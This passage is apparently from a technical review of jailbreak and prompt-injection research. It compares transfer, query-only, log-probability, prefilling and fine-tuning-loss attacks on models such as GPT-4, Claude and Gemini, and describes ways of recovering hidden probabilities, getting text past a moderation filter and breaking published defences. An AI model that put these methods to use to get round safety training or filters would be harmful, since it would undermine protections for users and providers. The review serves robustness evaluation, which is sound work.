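Part of the explanation is whether an attack changes a model's input or its internal state. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, call the first a data-space attack and the second a representation-space attack. They show the difference with a simplified network that turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and combines them using weights $w$ to give the output $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network stores the same information in another form, using an invertible matrix $Q$:

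$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and a data-space attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which are usually different. For example, suppose each network has two internal numbers, and the first network outputs its first number while the second network outputs its second. Adding 1 to the first number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

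A match is very unlikely with thousands of numbers. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $H$ is 4,096, the effect of the first network's best attack is on average about 1.2% as large on the second network, and half the time the attack pushes the output in the wrong direction.

Experiments on real models fit this account. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts, which are sequences of embeddings that need not match any real words, and found that they mostly failed on other language models. Text suffixes did better when optimised on pairs of vision-language models and tested on 14 others without images. A single suffix's ASR could be anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and there was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model. The theory explains why text attacks can transfer, but it can't predict how much a particular attack's ASR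 will fall on another model, because it assumes that the two models compute exactly the same function, and real models don't.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for features of successful suffixes. They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. For each model they computed a refusal direction, which is the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the state further away from refusal were more likely to work on requests other than the one they were built for. A one-standard-deviation increase in this push was associated with about 4 times the odds of success on Llama 3.2 and 35 times the odds on Llama 2. Adding a reward for this push to GCG's objective raised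 success on Llama 3.2 only from 1.4% to 2.1%, so the correlation is more useful for predicting which suffixes transfer than for producing them.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to break, worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5 suffixes did on Llama 3.2. *Snare* (2026) likewise found that Llama 3 8B gave the most transferable suffixes of three surrogates. A resistant surrogate may force the search to find a stronger suffix. But resistant surrogates aren't reliably better, since in the RAILS results Qwen was a better single surrogate for GPT-3.5 Turbo than either Llama model.

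Similarity between the models also matters. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and compared every pair. They measured similarity by checking whether two models represented the same harmless prompts as close to one another. A jailbreak prompt's strength on one model was a good guide to whether it would work on the other for all of the very similar pairs, but for only some of the less similar pairs.

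An attacker can make a surrogate more similar to the target by training it to imitate the target's answers. When Angell and colleagues did this using only answers to harmless requests, attacks on the retrained surrogates transferred better. A transfer test with a standard surrogate may therefore underestimate an attacker who collects such answers first.

Even a surrogate trained on the same data as its target can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. When two models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, the success rates of individual jailbreak prompts on the two models had a correlation of 0.984. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, followed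 by the same safety training, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779.

The same jailbreak template, out of 91, worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. An evaluator who finds the best template on a surrogate and tries only that one on the target will often miss a better one. But the loss in success was small. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another run. These were existing prompts, many of them written by people, so the result may not hold for suffixes that a search has fitted closely to one model.

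### What a failed transfer shows

A successful transfer attack shows that someone with no access to the target's internals can break it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the target may be robust or merely unlike the surrogate. The attack may also have been weak even on the surrogate, or a filter may have stopped it.

Yang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both as surrogates and as targets, and their results show that a failed transfer attack can be misleading. With their improved objective, prompts built on Llama 2 had an ASR of only 5.2% on Llama 3, while prompts built on Llama 3 itself had an ASR of 85.2%. On Llama 2, prompts built on Llama 3 had an ASR of 21.0%, and prompts built on Llama 2 itself had 77.8%. The requests, judge and method were the same, so the transferred prompts failed mainly because they were built on a different model. If Llama 3 had been a closed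 model, an evaluator relying on this transfer test could have mistaken it for a very robust model.

A query-only attack on the target can help to tell the explanations apart. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Attacks optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, a closed model from 2025. TAP, which could use GPT-5's own replies, succeeded about 5% of the time, so GPT-5 was not immune. With the same kind of access, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3-4B, which suggests that much of GPT-5's resistance was real.

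## How much can an attacker learn through an ordinary interface?

An attacker who can query a closed model doesn't have to rely on transfer, because the model's own responses can guide the search. The kind and amount of help available depend on the provider. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) lists what commercial interfaces offered in early 2024. One of Cohere's returned the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none. Anthropic let customers prefill the start of a reply, but OpenAI did not.

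### Attacks that read only the replies

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model receives a harmful request and writes a prompt meant to get the target to answer it. The target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply complies with the request. If it doesn't, the attacking model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, with no record of earlier attempts.

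An attacker can learn from a refusal, for instance if it mentions which part of the request was the problem. But PAIR had few chances to do this when Chao and colleagues tested it. They ran 30 separate conversations for each request, with at most three prompts in each, so much of PAIR's success may come from making many fresh starts.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which adds branching and pruning. At each step, the attacking model writes several variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for the original information, and TAP sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the replies from 1 to 10. If none gets a 10, TAP keeps only the prompts with the best scores for the next step. The scores guide the search as the loss does in GCG, but much more coarsely, since many different refusals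 will get the same score.

On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. Without pruning off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even with 40 runs per request.

Mehrotra and colleagues also took the prompts that had worked on Vicuna 13B and tried them unchanged on closed models. TAP had broken Vicuna on 49 of the 50 requests, so the transfer results can be recalculated as a share of all 50 and set beside the direct results. All the targets date from 2024 or earlier:

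| Target | Prompts transferred from Vicuna | TAP run directly on the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 94% |
| PaLM-2 | 24% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 54% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8% | 60% |

Part of this gap comes from extra attempts, because the direct attack could send dozens of prompts per request and the transfer attack sent one. The direct rates may also be somewhat too high. TAP stops when GPT-4 gives a reply the top score and counts that reply as a success, so every extra query is another chance for a false positive. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human labels, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies. Mehrotra and colleagues also judged replies by hand and got similar results, so GPT-4's judging errors probably don't explain most of the gap.

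With PAIR, the gap between transferred and direct attacks varies more by target model. Prompts built on Vicuna would have succeeded on about 46% of all requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 51% for direct attacks. On Gemini Pro they would have succeeded on about 22%, compared with 73% for direct attacks.

Attacks that relied only on a model's replies rarely succeeded against some models. On Llama 2 7B, PAIR and TAP each succeeded on only 4% of requests in the studies that introduced them.

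### Random search with log-probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used whatever each model's interface offered. Where they could see log-probabilities, they combined a hand-written prompt with random search. The search adds a suffix to the prompt, then changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at random and keeps the change if the reply becomes more likely to start with a chosen word of agreement. It tries up to 10,000 changes and never computes a gradient. For harder requests, it can start from a suffix that worked on an easier one, which the researchers call self-transfer. Later papers call the attack LAA.

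The search scores only the first token of the reply, so it is practical on a limited interface. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens, and the hand-written prompt alone often brought the chosen word into that list.

The researchers tested 50 requests and counted a success only when GPT-4 gave the reply the top score. These are the results on models whose log-probabilities they could see, all from 2024 or earlier:

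| Model | Log-probabilities available | Standard prompt alone | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | All | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | All | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | All | 20% | 100% |
| R2D2 | All | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Top 20 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Top 20 | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Top 20 | 0% | 100% |

The attack also reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) on four open-weight models with weaker safety training: Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini and Nemotron-4 340B. On Llama 2 7B, random search raised the ASR from 0% to 50%, and self-transfer raised it to 100%. PAIR and TAP achieved only 4%, although they used many fewer queries.

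Two of the models needed their own prompts. For R2D2, which HarmBench's developers had trained to resist GCG, a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer worked on 90% of requests before any search. A customised prompt for GPT-4o worked on 72%. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that testers have to adapt their attacks, because no single method worked well on every model and testing with a fixed set can greatly overestimate robustness. But adapting attacks makes the results harder to compare, since a model's ASR then depends partly on how much effort the researchers put into attacking it.

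The signal from OpenAI's interface was also noisy. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with settings that should have made its output repeatable, the log-probabilities still varied, so a change to the suffix could look like an improvement by chance. Someone running their own copy of a model can usually avoid most of this noise.

### Claude, without log-probabilities

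Random search could not run on the Claude models, because Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tried a suffix they had optimised on GPT-4, and separately they prefilled the reply with an opening that agreed to the request. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded on a single try with each method:

| Model | Prompt only | Prompt and GPT-4 suffix | Prompt and prefilling |
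|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 100% |

Results on Claude 3 Opus show how much one feature of an interface can matter. With the same requests and judge, the transferred suffix never worked, even with 100 tries per request, while prefilling worked on 76% of requests at the first try and on all of them within ten tries.

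With up to 100 tries, prefilling scored 100% on all seven models. The figure for Claude 2.1 is too high because GPT-4 counted as successes some replies that repeated an outline from the prompt without filling it in.

Control of the system prompt mattered too. On Claude 2.0, the transferred suffix worked on 2% of requests in one try when the whole prompt was in the user's message, and on 90% when most of it was in the system prompt. Developers can write the system prompt, but people using a chat app usually can't, so results for one group may not apply to the other.

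In the paper's summary of results, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus all have an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers attacked GPT-4o using log-probabilities, Sonnet with a transferred suffix and Opus with prefilling. The summary lists the method beside each result, but quoting only the percentages omits the fact that these closed models faced three different kinds of attack.

### Combining a surrogate with the target's log-probabilities

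Unlike a pure transfer attack, PAL uses the surrogate only to choose which edits to test on the target. It computes gradients on the surrogate, shortlists promising changes as GCG does, and discards those that the surrogate scores poorly. It then queries the target with the remaining candidates and keeps the one that scores best based on the target's log-probabilities. Sitawarin and colleagues call PAL a black-box attack, though it is grey-box by this report's definition.

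PAL needs the probability of particular words, which were often missing from the five that OpenAI's interface returned. Sitawarin and colleagues got round this with logit bias, a setting that lets customers make a chosen token more or less likely. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) used the same setting in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. A bias of $b$ multiplies the token's weight by $e^b$ before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the interface returns a probability of $q$ for the boosted token, its original probability $p$ was

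$$p=\frac{q}{e^{b}(1-q)+q}$$

For example, if a bias of 10 produces a probability of 2.2%, the original probability was about one in a million, which is too small to notice from the replies.

Sitawarin and colleagues allowed PAL 25,000 queries per request and labelled the replies by hand. On Llama 2 7B, which they treated as if it were closed, PAL succeeded on 48% of 50 requests. A version that chose edits at random, without a surrogate, succeeded on 26%, and TAP on 4%. The richer signal helped less on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where text-only attacks already worked well. PAL reached 84% on the June 2023 version and 74% on the November version, compared with 80% and 58% for TAP. (Two of the TAP figures, for Llama 2 and the June version, come from Mehrotra and colleagues, who scored replies slightly differently.)

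On the November version, PAL's successful attacks took an average of about 6,100 queries, compared with 29 for TAP. They still cost about half as much ($0.88 against $1.68), because most of PAL's queries requested only one token and TAP's cost also included using GPT-4 as a judge.

PAL also suggests one reason pure transfer fails. As the search improved the attack on the target, the surrogate's loss often stopped falling or rose. An attacker watching only the surrogate's loss would have rejected some of the edits that worked. Training the surrogate on the target's replies brought the two losses closer.

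Hayase and colleagues compared transfer with a richer signal more directly, on a harder task. Their attack had to make the model produce one exact harmful sentence, whereas an ordinary jailbreak can succeed with any compliant answer. The target was Vicuna 7B, from 2023:

- When the researchers optimised prompts entirely on Vicuna 13B and transferred them, none of the 574 sentences appeared.
- When Vicuna 13B supplied the gradients and the target's own loss chose between candidates, the attack succeeded on 38.8%.
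- When the target supplied both, it succeeded on 79.1%.

On the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the attack produced 79.6% of the sentences for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The starting prompt produced 28% before any search. The surrogate, Mistral 7B without safety training, had no refusals, so a transfer attack couldn't have used it to learn to overcome them, but it was still useful for finding edits. These rates can't be compared with ordinary jailbreak rates because the task is different.

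Filters can also reveal information. OpenAI's content-moderation interface returned a numerical score for each category of harmful content, and Hayase and colleagues used the scores to search for text that would lower them. After about 2,000 requests, they found a suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new harmful sentences past the filter. About a third of the sentences in the full set had passed without a suffix.

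### Losses from a fine-tuning interface

A provider that hides log-probabilities in its chat interface can still reveal similar information through a fine-tuning interface. These interfaces let customers train a closed model on their own examples, and they report a loss that measures how well the model predicts the wanted answers. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this loss to attack Google's Gemini models. They submitted candidate prompts as training examples, each paired with the reply they wanted, and set the learning rate so low that the model barely changed. The reported loss then approximated the loss that GCG minimizes. Google's interface shuffled the examples, so the researchers also had to work out which loss belonged to which prompt.

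Their attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses:

| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with real losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The random search helped because the researchers tried many variants and kept the best result for each of the 40 examples. Just over half of the total improvement came from the losses. The random search is a useful control because many other comparisons change both the attacker's signal and the number of attempts at once.

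Attacks also transferred well between the two Gemini models. Those built on 1.0 Pro succeeded 50–60% of the time on 1.5 Flash, compared with 65.3% for direct attacks. A close relative of a closed model may therefore be a much better surrogate for it than an unrelated open-weight model.

In principle, the method should also work for jailbreaks, since it estimates the same loss, but the success rates probably would not carry over. Many of the injected instructions were harmless, such as stating a wrong answer to a calculation, so the model had no reason to refuse them. Injections meant to direct someone to a phishing site worked on only about 10% of examples with 1.5 Flash and 20% with 1.0 Pro. A jailbreak would also require the attacker to submit harmful answers as training data, which a provider could screen for, though Labunets and colleagues note that attackers might disguise such data.

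### When the interface changes

Google responded to this attack in April 2025. It stopped allowing very low learning rates and set a minimum batch size of four, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single prompt. These limits also restrict legitimate customers, who use the same controls to train models well.

OpenAI had already narrowed its interface in stages. Until about September 2023, customers could get log-probabilities for text they supplied, so they could score a complete target reply with one query. After OpenAI withdrew this, attackers turned to logit bias, and in March 2024 OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, this made attacks such as PAL ineffective. Hayase and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could still raise a token's bias until it just became the model's top choice, then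 infer its probability from the bias required. Finding that bias to within 0.01 on a range of 30 takes about 12 queries, so the attack remained possible but needed many more queries.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models return log-probabilities only when reasoning is turned off, so results that rely on log-probabilities may not apply to customers who leave reasoning on.

Anthropic was still advertising prefilling as a "unique ability" of Claude in mid-2025. By October 2025, its documentation listed prefilling as unavailable with extended thinking. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's release note, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling on any cloud service.

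Anthropic has introduced measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. These measures could also hinder attackers who train a surrogate to imitate their target, as Angell and colleagues did to make their attacks transfer better.

Withdrawing a feature can lower a model's measured ASR without any change to the model. Suppose Anthropic had disabled prefilling on Claude 3 Opus and changed nothing else. An evaluator repeating the tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues would have seen the ASR fall from 100% to 0%, because only the transferred suffix would have remained. Yet TAP, which needs only text, succeeded on 60% of the same 50 requests. In the earlier notation, disabling prefilling removes attacks from $A_C$, so the vulnerability $V_C(m)$ can fall. The measured ASR can fall much further if the evaluator doesn't try the remaining attacks.

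The same problem affects comparisons over time. Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefilling to get a 100% ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. If a text-only attack on Claude Fable 5.2 now had a lower ASR, the difference would reflect both the loss of prefilling and any improvement in the model.

Evaluators can also miss the change. A testing program that counts Anthropic's error for prefilled requests as a refusal would report an attack success rate of 0%. Agno's software avoids the error by adding a user message after the prefilled text. Claude would then answer that message instead of continuing the attacker's opening, so the evaluator would be measuring a different attack from the one they meant to run.

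## On the same model, do white-box attacks succeed more often?

White-box attacks usually succeed more often than black-box attacks on the same model, though not always. Someone with the model's weights can also run any black-box attack, so their best attack is at least as good as that of someone without the weights. But on some models, the gradient attacks researchers have run do much worse than attacks that use only the model's replies, and on at least one model a gradient attack does worse than asking the harmful question directly.

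### Possible and realised strength

In the notation used earlier, $V_{\text{white}}(m)\ge V_{\text{black}}(m)$. This also holds at a fixed budget if the attacker knows which kind of attack works better, because an attacker with the weights can still spend the whole budget on text prompts.

A study, however, tests only a few attacks, and its best result can come from either the white-box or the black-box ones. Suppose the best possible attack would succeed on 90% of requests with the weights and 80% without them, but a study gets 40% with GCG, a white-box attack, and 60% with TAP, a black-box attack. Both results are valid lower bounds, but their order is reversed. The evaluator can fix this by counting TAP among the white-box attacker's options and reporting 60% for both.

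### Paired results from HarmBench

Measuring how often the order reverses requires results for different attacks on the same model, with the same requests and judge. HarmBench provides many such results. Mazeika and colleagues built it because earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups. It has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with images, and its first study covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. The researchers fixed the length of the replies because changing the length alone could move the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under older judges. Their judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. HarmBench does not allow attacks to use this judge during their search, which makes it harder for them to succeed by exploiting its errors.

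The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded across the 400 text requests for four models, all from 2023 or early 2024. "No attack" means sending the request unaltered. The last column is for GCG suffixes optimised on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models. Llama 2 7B was one of these, so its figure in that column isn't a true transfer result.

| Model | No attack | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG suffixes from the surrogates |
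|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 32.5% | 0.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| Orca 2 7B | 39.0% | 46.0% | 71.0% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 61.1% |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% | 0.0% |

On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded more than three times as often as either query-only attack. On Orca 2 7B, it succeeded less often than both, and its success rate was only seven points higher than that of the unaltered request. Suffixes built on other models worked better on Orca 2 than suffixes built on Orca 2 itself. Orca 2 and the two Vicuna models are all fine-tuned from Llama 2, which may be why the suffixes transferred so well. But a suffix is only text, so the direct search could in principle have found equally good ones, and it did not, even though it used Orca 2's own gradients.

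GCG beat the better of PAIR and TAP on 14 of the 19 models for which it has results. It lost on R2D2, SOLAR, Starling and both sizes of Orca 2. Five of the 19 gaps are under four points, small enough to be due to chance.

Most of these reversals disappear if the attacker tries a second method. AutoDAN, which uses token probabilities but no gradients, did better than GCG on 10 of the 19 models, though it almost never worked on Llama 2. The better of GCG and AutoDAN, which both need more access than PAIR and TAP, beat the better of those two on every model except R2D2. On the other models where GCG lost, the cause seems to be weaknesses in GCG itself, since an attacker with the same access could do better.

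Three other gradient methods, PEZ, GBDA and UAT, succeeded less often than the better of PAIR and TAP on all 19 models. Someone who tested only those three would have concluded that gradients don't help.

The averages that Mazeika and colleagues give for each attack are misleading on this question. GCG averages 54.3% and TAP 45.2%, but TAP's average includes ten more models, eight of them closed and mostly hard to break. On the 19 models that both attacks cover, TAP averages 51.2%, so about two thirds of the gap comes from the choice of models. The remaining gap may still overstate GCG's advantage, because the researchers saved money by running PAIR and TAP with Mixtral 8x7B instead of the closed helper models used in the original versions. They acknowledge that such replacements can weaken attacks.

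### A study in which templates won

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, came to the opposite conclusion, that white-box attacks are less effective than black-box ones. (This is a different team from the one that wrote the *SoK* survey.) They ran nine attacks with 60 harmful questions. The most successful attacks included a collection of jailbreak templates that people had written, which need no access to the model's internals. These are some of their results on two models from 2023:

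| Attack | Vicuna 7B, questions broken | Vicuna 7B, success per try | Llama 2 7B, questions broken | Llama 2 7B, success per try |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 55% | 14.1% | 28% | 0.4% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 20.4% | 13% | 1.4% |
| PAIR | 95% | 14.8% | 73% | 2.8% |
| TAP | 83% | 12.8% | 38% | 1.8% |
| Templates | 100% | 57.0% | 83% | 3.3% |

(The paper prints 0.04% for GCG's success per try on Llama 2, but its own counts, 54 successes in 12,262 tries, give 0.44%.)

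The attacks had very unequal budgets. A question counted as broken if any try worked, and the templates had 385 tries per question, while GCG had about 15 on Vicuna. GCG also ran for at most 75 steps on Vicuna, compared with 500 in the original work. These differences probably mattered a good deal. Against the same version of Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 90.0% of HarmBench's standard requests and PAIR on 65.5%, the reverse of their order here.

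Success per try is a fairer measure, although it still counts GCG's unfinished suffixes as failures. On Vicuna, the templates worked on more than half of all tries, so they would have done well with any number of tries. On Llama 2, their lead over GCG depends on the number of tries, because a single template prompt worked only 3.3% of the time, while a run of GCG succeeded on 28% of the questions. HarmBench, which counts individual prompts, reports a similar figure for GCG on Llama 2 (32.5%) but only 0.8% for human-written templates.

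The number of tries can't explain the result for PAIR on Llama 2. Xu, Liu and colleagues sent about 72 prompts per question and succeeded on 73% of the questions, while Chao and colleagues allowed up to 90 and succeeded on only 4% of their requests. The first set of questions may have been easier, since some of the 60 concern adult content or privacy. The judges also differed. The 2024 study used a fine-tuned classifier with an accuracy of 92%, and small errors add up when each question gets hundreds of tries. If a judge mistook one refusal in 200 for a success, at random, it would count about 85% of the questions as successes after 385 tries each, even if the model had refused every time.

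Many of the 767 successes on Llama 2 were probably real. One template accounted for 96 of them, when an even spread would have given it about ten, and random errors wouldn't produce that pattern. The 83% could still be much too high.

White-box access can also strengthen attacks that don't use gradients, such as the templates. Llama 2's chat format puts markers around each message. When Xu, Liu and colleagues left out one of these markers, the templates' success rate per try rose from 3.3% to 13.9%, and at least one try succeeded on each of the 60 questions. Someone running their own copy of a model can change this formatting, while a chat service normally adds it automatically.

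### When a lower loss doesn't help

Xu, Liu and colleagues tracked GCG's loss for only one question, which they chose at random. Vicuna's loss levelled off after 12 steps, and the attack had succeeded five times by then. Llama 2 still refused after 75 steps, even though its loss ended much lower than Vicuna's.

Suppose the opening has ten tokens. Model A gives the first token a probability of 0.01, because it nearly always starts with a refusal, but once that token is in place it gives each of the other nine 0.99. The loss is 4.7. Model B gives the first token 0.6 and each of the others 0.5, for a loss of 6.7. Model A has the lower loss but will almost always refuse, while Model B will usually begin to agree, even if it then words the opening differently. The total loss is misleading here because the first token decides between refusal and compliance, but the other nine can outweigh it in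 the sum.

A better objective can make the same gradients far more useful. Yang and colleagues showed this on Llama 3 8B by loosening GCG's requirements.

### When the search gets stuck

Even with a good objective, GCG has to search over whole tokens, and it chooses each swap by its immediate effect on the loss. Suppose the loss is 5, changing either of two tokens alone would raise it to 6, and changing both would lower it to 2. GCG will probably miss the pair, because whichever change came first would raise the loss. Restarting from another suffix may help, but each restart takes as much computation as the first run.

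The embedding attack by Ciosek and colleagues, which avoids searching over tokens, worked far more often than GCG on Qwen3-4B. RAILS searches over tokens without using gradients, and it beat GCG on Llama 2 7B.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" for this reason and generally recommend attacks that work on the wording directly.

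Images are different because an attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient closely. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack of this kind, though not a jailbreak. The attacker alters an image slightly so that the model gives the same answer but reports the wrong level of confidence in it. An attacker who had gradients and knew which answers were correct made the confidence scores worse than chance in 83 of 84 combinations of score, model and benchmark. When the confidence score came from a separate model, it became less reliable as the attacker's access to that model increased from transfer to queries to gradients. So the expected order does appear when gradients work well.

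### When a defence spoils the gradient

A defence can also leave the attacker without useful gradients, which is called gradient masking, while the model remains easy to attack. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, which attackers can fool with changes too slight for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

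Some defences cleaned up the image before classifying it, using a step $g$ that barely changes the image but has no usable gradient. Rounding the pixel values would be a simple example. An attacker who tries to compute a gradient through $g$ gets nothing helpful. Athalye and colleagues got round this by running $g$ as normal and then, when working backwards, treating it as if it had done nothing. If $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{x}$ the current image, this gives

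$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The approximation works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$. Other defences changed the image at random, so a gradient computed for one version was wrong for the next. Against these defences, the researchers averaged the gradients over many random versions.

They also list warning signs that a defence is masking gradients. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, which suggests that the white-box attack failed for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

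R2D2 is far more vulnerable to TAP, a black-box attack, than to GCG, a white-box attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the Mistral 7B base model with code from the Zephyr project, so they treat Zephyr 7B as the natural comparison. GCG's attack success rate falls from 69.5% on Zephyr to 5.5% on R2D2, but TAP's falls only from 66.5% to 60.8%. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested training against several kinds of attack.

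GCG even succeeded less often on R2D2 than unaltered requests did (5.5% against 14.2%). Most of that difference comes from requests that include background material, which succeeded 48% of the time unaltered and 21% with GCG. R2D2 had learned to give a fixed refusal to prompts with GCG suffixes, so adding one probably helped it recognise an attack.

R2D2 differs somewhat from the defences with a broken $g$ because its gradients exist and correctly describe the loss. After its training, a lower loss no longer means the model will comply, so an attacker needs a different objective or a different kind of prompt, such as the one Andriushchenko and colleagues found.

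The warning sign is harder to interpret for language models than for image classifiers. GCG also lost to query-only attacks on Orca 2 and SOLAR, whose developers had used no special defence against it. Gradient attacks on images are strong enough that a loss to a black-box attack is surprising, but gradient attacks on text often lose for the ordinary reasons above. An evaluator who sees the sign should conclude that the white-box result is too low, and then look for the cause.

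### Paired results from 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues ran PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN, which they described as black-box, grey-box and white-box attacks respectively, on the same seven open-weight models. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, the grey-box LAA succeeded on 90% of requests and the white-box AutoDAN on 54%. This is weaker evidence against a white-box advantage than the labels suggest, because both attacks use token probabilities and neither uses gradients.

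The same attack's success rate can also vary widely between studies. In their tests, LAA succeeded on only 2% of requests with Llama 2 7B, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 100% on the same model. The length of the search and the choice of starting point may explain much of the difference, which is larger than most of the gaps between white-box and black-box attacks in HarmBench.

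Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they usually got success rates above 90%, though most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They used gradients on only one defence, RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. Against RPO, the gradient-based attack GCG succeeded on 96% of requests, and the other attack, which uses reinforcement learning, succeeded on 98%. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each, and learns to write better ones.

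The two-point difference is too small to show which attack is stronger. When a defence is this weak, every competent attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time, so success rates can't show how much the extra access helps. In HarmBench, likewise, GCG's largest leads over query-only attacks were on the Llama 2 models, which were hard to break, and its lead on Zephyr was only three points.

The reinforcement learning attack wasn't limited to text either. Its score combined a harmfulness rating with the probability the target gave to a chosen harmful reply, so it was a grey-box attack by this report's definition. It succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop harmful replies, but Nasr and colleagues did not try a gradient-based attack on that defence.

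A poor objective can also misdirect this kind of attack. Against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, the attacking model could choose both the term it wanted the target to produce and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repeated text, but was not evidence of a real weakness in the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such successes.

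One of their comparisons changed only what the attacker knew. MELON is a defence that runs an AI agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. An automated search given no information about MELON got past it 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers gave the search full information about how MELON works, the figure rose to 95%, because the search produced instructions that applied only in the first run. White-box, grey-box and black-box labels don't cover this kind of information, although a defender can keep it secret just like weights.

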